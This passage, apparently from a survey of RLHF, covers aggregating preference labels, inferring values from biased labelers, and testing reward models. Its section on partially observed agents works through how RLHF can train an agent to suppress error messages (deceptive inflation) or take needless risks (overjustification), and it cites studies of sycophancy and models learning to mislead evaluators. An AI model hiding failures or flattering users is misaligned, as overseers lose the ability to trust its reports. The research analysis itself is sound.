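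The stronger proposal is to collect several labels per pair and train only on the majority's choice. The fitted reward then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat by majority, a method called the Copeland rule. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none. Xiao and colleagues prove that this method satisfies both axioms when scores are unrestricted and everyone gives a complete ranking. Ge and colleagues show that with linear rewards, no rule based only on majority choices can guarantee Pareto optimality. They design a different rule that satisfies both axioms by choosing among the rankings that the features allow and that agree with every unanimous preference.

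| Training labels | Reward | Pareto optimal? | Consistent with majorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | Any score for each answer | Yes | No |
| All labels | Weighted sum of features | No | No |
| One label per pair | Any score for each answer | No | Yes, for the recorded labels |
| Majority label per pair | Any score for each answer | Yes | Yes |
| Majority label per pair | Weighted sum of features | No | Yes |

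Majority labels discard any information the shares contain about the strength of a preference. The axioms don't protect people with strong preferences either. In the example with 60 and 40 people, majority consistency requires the answer that leaves the average person worse off by 3.4. A developer who wants high average welfare needs a different method from one who wants majority rule, and the comparisons can't determine which goal to choose.

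### Doing without a single reward

Some methods never reduce the pairwise choices to one score per answer. The best known is Nash learning from human feedback. It trains a model that takes two answers and predicts the share of people who prefer the first, which lets the model represent cycles. The method then looks for a policy whose answers no other allowed policy can beat more than half the time. For the five people and their colours, that policy always answers blue. For the three equal groups, with no KL limit, it answers A, B and C a third of the time each.

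Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, with or without a KL limit. At k = 5 its worst-case distortion is 2.5, so it still falls well short of the best outcome in some populations. It uses the same preference shares as RLHF, and if 60% of people reliably choose A, it picks A however strongly the other 40% prefer the alternative.

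Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning prepares for the worst possible opponent, which makes it more pessimistic than reward-based training and perhaps not what a developer needs. They propose moving step by step from each answer to ones that people prefer to it. From answer x, the next answer is y with probability proportional to

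π_ref(y) · exp( U(x, y) )

where U(x, y) can be the log-odds that people prefer y to x. Repeating the step leads to a stable mix of answers. Take the three equal groups again, and a starting model that writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. A reward fitted to equally frequent comparisons is the same for all three answers, so RLHF leaves the policy where it was, although two thirds of people would rather have C than A. The step-by-step method settles at about 74% A, 9% B and 17% C.

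Training on a reward can produce much of that change. If each answer's reward is its average log-odds of being preferred to the starting model's own answers, ordinary KL training with β = 1 gives 78% A, 6% B and 16% C. Koriyama and Liang prove more generally that when the part of the preferences that no reward can represent is small, both their method and Nash learning stay close to that reward-based policy and make the same correction to it, nearly all of it within two steps. The gain from these methods therefore depends on how cyclic human choices are, which nobody seems to have measured.

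Models that predict pairwise preferences without scoring each answer also can't do some of the things engineers use rewards for. Choosing the best of 16 answers takes 16 scores with a reward, but comparing every pair takes 120 predictions, and the results may form a cycle with no best answer. Engineers can't set a minimum score because the answers have no individual scores. They also can't add up scores across prompts, so they don't know how much a better medication answer matters relative to a better thank-you note, and policy A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A.

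A less drastic change is to predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on Anthropic's data, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of one safe and one harmful response to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. A model that spread each answer's score over several levels did so in 32.1% of pairs when judged by its average score, but in only 13.4% when judged by a very low percentile, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. An answer that is both helpful and harmful gets a wide range of scores, so using a low percentile lowers its score. Comparisons alone don't determine the scale of these ranges, so their widths should be interpreted with some caution.

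A developer who knows something about each user also doesn't need to find one answer that suits everybody. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that gives different answers to different groups, which may overlap. With enough data, the best guarantee for the whole population holds for every group separately. The data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but small groups require more. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

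They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using held-out ratings to measure welfare. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test had only four options, far fewer than the answers a chatbot can give, and the method requires the developer to specify the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. Where that is possible, the 60 people who prefer A can get A and the 40 who prefer B can get B, so nobody has to work out whose preference is stronger, which is the hardest part of the problem.

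## Finding out what the labelers were judging

A reward function can fit labelers' choices perfectly without measuring the quality of the answers, because the labelers may have been judging something else. Suppose 95% of labelers pick a correct answer about medication over one that gives a dangerous dose. They may have noticed the dangerous dose, or they may have picked the correct answer because it was longer and more confident. The fitted reward is the same either way, so a policy trained on it may learn to write long, confident answers that are wrong.

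### The same choices fit many values

To infer what people value from their choices, an observer needs some account of how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the observer can't infer that account from the choices. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

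The proof takes one line. Pick any reward function at all, and pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The pair fits. More data can't help, because the argument already gives the observer perfect knowledge of the behaviour. Here are three pairs that fit the medication choices:

| What labelers value | How they choose | Share picking the correct answer |
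|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | They pick what they value, except for a 5% rate of slips | 95% |
| The dangerous answer | They pick the opposite of what they value, except for a 5% rate of slips | 95% |
| Neither answer | They pick the more confident answer 95% of the time | 95% |

Nobody believes the second row, but the reason for rejecting it comes from outside the data.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. A pair in which the person values nothing and simply behaves this way needs a program barely longer than that, so it is among the simplest.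 Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the second row, adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its opposite.

They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why it shifts the price more for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is less convincing, since a program for the behaviour must encode much of the same detail. If the shortest description of human behaviour includes people's actual values, the reasonable pair could be about as short as the degenerate ones. But the reversed pair would also be about as short, so simplicity still couldn't single out the reasonable pair.

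Breaking the tie requires an assumption about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. One such assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry model, is that labelers pick the better answer more often than not. This rules out the second row of the table but not the third, because a preference for confident answers fits the model just as well as a preference for correct ones.

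### What knowing the biases can add

Researchers have tried to infer people's biases along with their values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models people who hold false beliefs and discount the future inconsistently, and infers their preferences, beliefs and biases together from their moves in a small grid world. A few moves often fit several sets of preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes two algorithms that learn a demonstrator's bias from behaviour. Overall, both recovered more useful rewards than methods that assumed a particular bias, although assuming perfect rationality worked better in some cases where the demonstrator made no random errors. One algorithm had access to the true reward on some tasks, but this didn't always give it an advantage.

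A bias can even help an observer who understands it to infer the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver who may or may not like going fast. A far-sighted driver stays in the same lane either way, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. In their simulations with 64 possible reward functions, all but one of the types of bias they tried had some setting at which 30 steps of behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The labeling errors that reveal the size of a reward gap are another example of a helpful bias.

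The benefit depends on having the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased behaviour as rational behaviour with random noise, the inferred reward could be worse than the guess they started with. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the noise model. The study used simulated people, who had biases the researchers chose and who demonstrated tasks instead of comparing answers. With real labelers, an engineer has to find out which biases matter.

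### When labelers see only part of what happened

An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the labeler's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a labeler who sees observations o, such as a log file, instead of the full trajectory s. The labeler has a belief B(s|o), the probability that s happened given o, and judges each log by the average return it suggests:

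G_B(o) = Σₛ B(s|o) · G(s)

Here G(s) is the true return. The labeler chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_B in place of the reward. Ordinary RLHF assumes the labeler saw everything, so it learns how good each trajectory looks to the labeler.

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for programming graphics cards. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6, because the user would rather know about it.

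A hidden failure leaves the same log as not trying at all. Suppose a labeler who sees this log thinks the two explanations are equally likely. Not trying has a total reward of 1 and a hidden failure has a total of −5, so the labeler rates the log at the average, −2. A visible failure has a total of −4, and the labeler rates it correctly. Hiding the error therefore makes the labeler rate a failure 2 higher, even though it lowers the actual total by 1.

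| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average return | Average return as it looks to the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors, even though this labeler is fairly suspicious and dislikes hidden failures. If p is the labeler's suspicion and r is the extra cost of hiding, the ambiguous log looks worth 1 − p · (5 + r). Hiding pays whenever this exceeds −4, which means

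p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, honesty is the better strategy only if the labeler is more than 83% sure that a failure occurred when the log is silent.

A labeler can also be too suspicious. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver, and the labeler is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the labeler values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors shown is worth −2.5, and the labeler values it correctly, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that is best by the learned reward but not by the true one must show overjustification,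 deceptive inflation or both, compared with a truly best policy that the learned reward ranks lower.

An engineer who knew the labeler's beliefs could build them into the fitting step, but even unlimited choices by the labeler may not determine the return. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the choices determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the labeler thinks each one is. If the labeler thinks they are equally likely, a value of 10 for both fits the choices exactly as well as 0 for success with errors shown and 20 for success with errors suppressed. Under the second pair, suppressing errors earns 8 on average and showing them earns −1.5. A reward fitted with a perfect model of the labeler's beliefs could therefore still train the agent to hide its failures.

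In general, a change to the return is undetectable if it averages to zero under the labeler's belief for every log, and if some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce it. Because of the second condition, the return can sometimes be inferred even when a log is ambiguous. In another example, the log shows nothing both when a package installs successfully and when the agent never tries to install it. Rewards add up over steps, so other runs that the labeler sees clearly determine the reward for not trying. The labeler's choices about the ambiguous log then determine the reward for a successful install that the log doesn't show.

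Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated labeler, in four cases where ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy. Modelling the labeler's beliefs fixed every case except the one with hidden errors above. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain there too. They also prove that small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small mistakes in the return, provided no ambiguity remains. But beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about every state of a complex computer system. It may be more practical to let labelers question the agent about what it did, or to pay for a full inspection of some runs.

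The same problem can arise with an ordinary chatbot answer. The labeler sees the whole medication answer but may not know the safe dose, and so judges how plausible the answer looks.

### Judging decisions instead of results

Even labelers who see everything may not add up rewards in the way the fitting formula assumes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it contains no damage, but most people would prefer the second. The paper proposes that people judge how good the decisions were.

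They measure this by regret, which is how much expected return the actions in a clip gave up compared with the best possible actions:

regret = Σₜ ( V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) )

V*(sₜ) is the expected return from situation sₜ if every action from then on is the best available, and Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected return if the first action is aₜ and every later one is the best available. The chance of preferring one clip to another still follows the usual logistic curve, but it depends on the difference in regret instead of the difference in summed reward. Suppose a delivery van starts five steps from its destination and loses 1 point per step until it arrives. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in the other two steps further away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of labelers will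 prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on regret identify the best policies. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the clip is optimal. With unlimited comparisons of all clips of a given length, the clips that no other clip beats are therefore exactly the optimal ones. Any learned reward that reproduces the preferences must have the same unbeaten clips, so it has the same optimal actions in every situation. The proof requires only that people choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time, and it still holds if they never make an error. It does not show that preferences reveal how much better the best policies are than the others.

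Summed reward lacks this guarantee. If the van's reward changes from −1 to +1 per step, clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so preferences between them don't change. But the best policy is now to drive forever. The earlier theorem on comparisons of whole trajectories avoids this case because trajectories can differ in length.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game, with rewards stated in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57% (a prediction loss of 0.57), compared with 54% for the summed-reward model (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended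 to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had also collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that part, the model produced a policy that did worse than moving at random.

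The two models are equivalent when labelers compare single chatbot answers. Both answers start from the same prompt and end the task, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The distinction matters for agents and long conversations, where a labeler may see only part of a task or may want to reward a sensible decision that turned out badly.

### Asking people to judge in a particular way

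An engineer can also try to get people to follow the preference model in use, rather than look for the model that fits them best. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in a similar delivery game. They showed people the regret or summed reward of each clip, trained them to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" For summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret, which "reflects better decision-making".

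| What the researchers changed | Model they wanted people to follow | People (changed / control) | Did choices move towards that model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the number for each clip | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showed the number for each clip | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on the same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
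| Trained people on the same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched games | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the numbers had clear effects, but it requires knowing the reward in advance, so it can't help anyone trying to learn it. Training is more practical. It may have failed for regret in a new game because people were tired, since they found regret harder to calculate and reported more trouble concentrating. It may also have failed because their untrained choices were already fairly close to the regret model. The last column is weaker evidence than the one before it, because the researchers judged improvement by looking at performance curves.

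The researchers also tried rewording the question in a game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, where a good decision could end badly. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to direct attention to where the van ended up, but it moved choices significantly towards the regret model. An engineer who rewords the instructions should check the effect, because a sensible-looking question can change choices in an unintended way.

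In one experiment, all groups learned the same rewards for a game, but their choices differed depending on the training and wording they were given. A preference dataset therefore partly reflects the interface used to collect it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people changed their judgements when they believed their answers would train a machine, and sometimes answered against their own opinion to teach it a norm.

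### When labelers don't look closely

Checking an answer takes effort, and labelers don't give every comparison the same amount. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, represents this with the formula

log-odds = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is the difference in worth that a labeler would see after careful thought, and β measures attention and is unrelated to the KL penalty. β works like the sharpness k(x) in the earlier noise formula, but it can differ between pairs of answers to the same prompt. The default η covers everything that sways the choice regardless of worth, such as the order of the answers or their formatting. When η and β are both zero, people split evenly however large Δ is. An even split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good or that the difference is hard to see, but the Bradley–Terry model always treats them as equally good.

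Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose that, judged carefully, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. A is long and technical, so labelers who skim can barely tell how good it is, while B and C are short and easy to compare.

| Pair | Difference in worth | Attention β | Share picking the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
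| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

If labelers compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the best answer comes second. The fitted order follows total wins, and B has more than A because B beats C easily, while A beats both B and C only narrowly. Xing shows that limited attention, like noise, does not distort the ranking if it is the same for every pair and there are no defaults. The cycle test can usually detect uneven attention.

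Some defaults pass the cycle test. Suppose each answer has a fixed amount of appeal b unrelated to its worth, for example because it sounds confident. The default for a pair is then the difference in appeal, and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly with a reward of β · worth + b, so no test of fit would reveal that appeal had affected the choices. In the medication example, the answers differ in worth by 10 and β = 0.1. If the dangerous answer has 2 more units of appeal, the log-odds of choosing the correct answer are 1 − 2 = −1, so only 27% of labelers pick it.

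Xing proves that choices alone can't separate worth, attention and defaults. For any proposed set of worths and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. Even with no defaults and a known β, low attention makes labels much less informative. If one of two answers is better by 1, a developer needs at least 324 labels to identify it with an error rate of at most 5% when β is 0.1, and at least 32,400 when β is 0.01.

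To look for signs of uneven attention, Xing analysed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where answers take more effort to check. This is only weak evidence about attention, because pooling different people and prompts can also create cycles. The votes compare models over many prompts, so they don't show how often choices between answers to one prompt are cyclic. The effect was also small, and giving each model a single score lost very little information about the votes.

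### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

Xing lists fluency, length, format and confidence as features that labelers can check with little effort. Several studies have measured how such features affect judgements of AI answers.

Length strongly affects which answer is preferred. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a reward that depended only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF gave over the starting model, as measured by a simulated judge rather than by people. In 2024, Chatbot Arena added differences in length and formatting to its Bradley–Terry fit of human votes. Length had a larger effect than headings, lists or bold text, and several models changed rank once the fit controlled for style. Such a correction can go too far, because a longer answer may win by containing more useful information.

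Labelers also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe the answers in thousands of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then used a regression to predict the human choices from these descriptions. With the other features held fixed, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer labelers chose. The regression covers only the features the researchers thought of, so labelers may have been responding to something else that often accompanies agreement.

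*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of confidence experimentally, by instructing models to write more or less assertively and asking crowdworkers to mark errors in the output. Judged against careful expert annotations, the crowdworkers missed factual errors more often in assertive text.

Training on such judgements can make the problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 on programming. The models in all these studies are now old. Newer models make fewer obvious errors, so a larger share of their errors is probably hard for labelers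 to notice.

### Separating these influences from quality

An engineer can test for a particular influence on the labelers by changing one thing and collecting new choices. The easiest test is to swap the order of the answers. If an answer wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, its log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41. Their average, 0.63, corresponds to a win rate of 65% with the effect of order removed.

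To test whether labelers are judging length or confidence, the engineer can change that feature of an answer while keeping its content the same. Suppose a long answer beats a short one 75% of the time, a log-odds of 1.10. The engineer then pads the short answer to the same length without adding information, and 62% of labelers prefer the padded version to the original, a log-odds of 0.49. If the effects add up, length accounts for 0.49 of the 1.10, and the remaining 0.61 corresponds to a 65% preference for the long answer's content. The main difficulty is changing only one feature. Padding can make an answer harder to follow, and removing a confident tone can remove a justified statement of certainty. Labelers should therefore also compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, so that a preference for length would favor the worse answer.

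Extra time or tools can reveal differences that labelers missed. Suppose labelers split evenly between two medication answers, and an engineer gives a random half of them a drug reference and ten more minutes. If 80% of that group then picks the same answer, the labelers had originally missed a difference in quality. The size of the shift doesn't measure how much better that answer is, because nobody knows how much attention the help added. If the split stays even, the answers may be equally good, or the help may have been the wrong kind.

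Expert re-labeling works in a similar way, with experts judging a random sample of the same pairs. The engineer needs at least two experts per pair to interpret the result. If experts disagree with the original labelers on 30% of pairs but with each other on 25%, most of the disagreement may be ordinary noise or a matter of taste. If the experts disagree with each other on only 5%, the original labelers probably missed something. The engineer can also check whether the overturned choices share a feature. If the original labelers had picked the longer answer in most of them, length is a likely cause.

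Experts can't correct for information they weren't shown. If an installation log mentions no failure, an expert who reads only the log has to guess, like everyone else, whether the agent hid one. Checking such judgements requires the full record of what the agent did, at least for a random sample of runs.

All of these checks assume that people judge better with more knowledge, more time or fewer distractions. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a mild one for questions like the right dose of a medication. It is less safe where experts' tastes differ from users', for example where experts like technical language that most users would find hard to read.

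## Testing a claim that a reward model captures human values

Researchers describe reward models in similar words but make claims of very different strength. *DualEval* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, calls one reward model "more human-aligned" than another because the first more often picks the answer that people preferred. This is the first of the four claims set out at the beginning, that comparisons establish the order of answers to one prompt.

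*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, calls an open reward model "a reliable signal for quantifying" how well an answer follows its instruction, because the model agrees with human judgements. Quantifying this requires the sizes of the reward gaps between answers to be right, which is the second claim. The study also plots reward gaps from a whole dataset together, which makes sense only if a gap of a given size means the same thing on every prompt, which is the third claim. Agreement with human judgements is evidence for the first claim only.

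*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, says that reward models output a number "proportional to (some aspects of) the quality of the input text". Taken literally, this is stronger than the third claim, because an answer twice as good would have to score twice as high, and adding the same offset to every score for a prompt would break that proportion. Malik and colleagues probably mean "proportional" loosely.

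The fourth claim, that a reward model captures human values, is mostly stated as an aim. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues that asks how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) calls reward models central to aligning language models with human values, then tests what the reward models have picked up from pretraining.

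### Agreement on held-out comparisons

Held-out accuracy, the usual evidence, is hard to interpret unless we also know how often people agree with one another. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports both. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. A model trained on these labels to write a scoring rubric for each query picked the preferred report in 65.7% of held-out pairs. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling on accuracy and concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

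The ceiling may be higher than that. Suppose a share m of people prefer the more popular report in a pair. Two people then agree with probability

m² + (1 − m)²

while a perfect predictor, which always names the more popular report, matches one person's choice with probability m. If every pair were equally contested, 71.4% agreement would mean that m is 82.7%, and that would be the ceiling. If the experts were unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 71.4%. The model is therefore somewhere between 6 and 17 points short of perfect, and only the lower figure supports the paper's conclusion. Against the majority vote of three experts, the ceiling could be as high as 92%.

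*DualEval* reports accuracy for two reward models on prompts from a site where people vote between answers:

| Kind of prompt | Pairs | The paper's own reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Outside mathematics, the better model's figures are close to the 72.4% that the InstructGPT reward models reached in 2022. With a sample of 195 coding pairs, the public model's coding results are barely distinguishable from guessing.

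These figures leave out pairs that voters called a tie, which makes the test easier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is stricter and tests models only on pairs where participants said one side was "much better", because those judgements were more repeatable. In its three-day repeat test, participants chose the same side 73.9% of the time where they had first said "much better" but only 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". This selection is reasonable, but accuracy on clear cases isn't comparable with accuracy on all cases.

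A reward model that scores close to the ceiling has learned how people like the labelers rank answers like those in the test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models that did very well on benchmarks, warns that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal even under a structured labeling protocol. It questions whether one reward model can capture the full range of human preferences.

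### What benchmark scores predict

Benchmarks use harder comparisons. RewardBench 2, for example, has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower than they did on the original RewardBench. The best one scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u".

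Malik and colleagues avoided using human preferences as the standard because preferences are subjective. Where possible, they used programs or manual checks to determine which answer is correct. A high score is therefore some evidence, unlike held-out accuracy, that a reward model responds to more than length or confidence. The test covers only matters with a fairly clear right answer, so it is informative about the medication question but not about the thank-you note.

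The sixth category, Ties, also tests the size of the gaps between scores. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 3 and "brown" 2. Both correct answers outscore the wrong one, but the gap between them is 2, while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 1. The benchmark penalizes this because training on such scores would teach a policy to prefer "red" to "green" more strongly than "green" to "brown". Ties therefore tests the second claim, but with only 102 prompts.

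The benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among samples. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests, and the results closely followed their benchmark scores. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models hardly helped because they had started from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

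Other studies also find weak links with training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models against 13 reward models and measured the improvement using another reward model as a proxy for the truth. *R-Align* (2026) tested generative reward models, which generate reasoning before a verdict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models fit individual users.

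| Score | Use of the reward | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Ranking accuracy (Shang and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Accuracy on three benchmarks (*R-Align*) | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best of n | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 0.37 |

Some of the low correlations are weak evidence. Those in *Personalized RewardBench* are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if each compared only six reward models, and with six models a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance. In *R-Align*, accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But the pattern fits the PPO result that benchmarks can rule out bad reward models but are poor at distinguishing among good ones. In *Nemotron-Cascade*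 (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained the same policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and similarly found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better policy. The policy trained against the smallest reward model tended to raise its reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed stable with the largest.

*R-Align* also scored the reward models on both their verdicts and their stated reasons. On the benchmark where accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with policy quality, this score had a correlation of 0.95. If the result holds elsewhere, a reward model that picks the right answer for the wrong reason produces a worse policy, even though accuracy counts that answer the same as one picked for the right reason.

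### Refitting on the same comparisons

Another test is to refit the reward model on the same comparisons with a different random seed or base model. If the two reward models fit the labels equally well but disagree about some new answers, the labels did not determine the reward for those answers.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared 25 reward models trained in this way. Their accuracy was nearly the same on data like the training data but diverged on other data. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the labels had still produced considerable agreement. Some of the differences may also be harmless, because the top answers may be almost equally good.

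*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared how far apart ten reward models scored the chosen and rejected answers, rather than which answer each model preferred. The models shared one base network, but their score gaps differed noticeably, so they did not differ only by a constant added to every score for a given prompt. They could still have differed mainly by an overall scale factor, which would not change how they rank policies. Rescaling each model's gaps to the same average size before comparing them would show whether this was the case.

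The clearest evidence about values comes from comparing reward models built on different base models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced a method that scores every word or word fragment in a reward model's vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" first, while the one built on Meta's Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" first.

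Christian and colleagues measured the difference with lists of words that psychologists use for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "friends" and "love". Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the rankings depended on the question as well as the words.

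The same difference exists before anybody collects a comparison. For any two language models π₁ and π₂, the quantity

r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) )

is the reward that would turn π₁ into π₂ under KL training, with c(x) as the prompt offset. The raw ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever write. A word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each ratio by the word's average probability under the two models. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, "Freedom" came first, and "Love" came last apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of the two model families that they tried.

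To see whether comparisons remove the difference between reward models built on Gemma and Llama, researchers trained reward models from both with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. In runs with different amounts of data, the gap closed at roughly 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. A large gap also remained in reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

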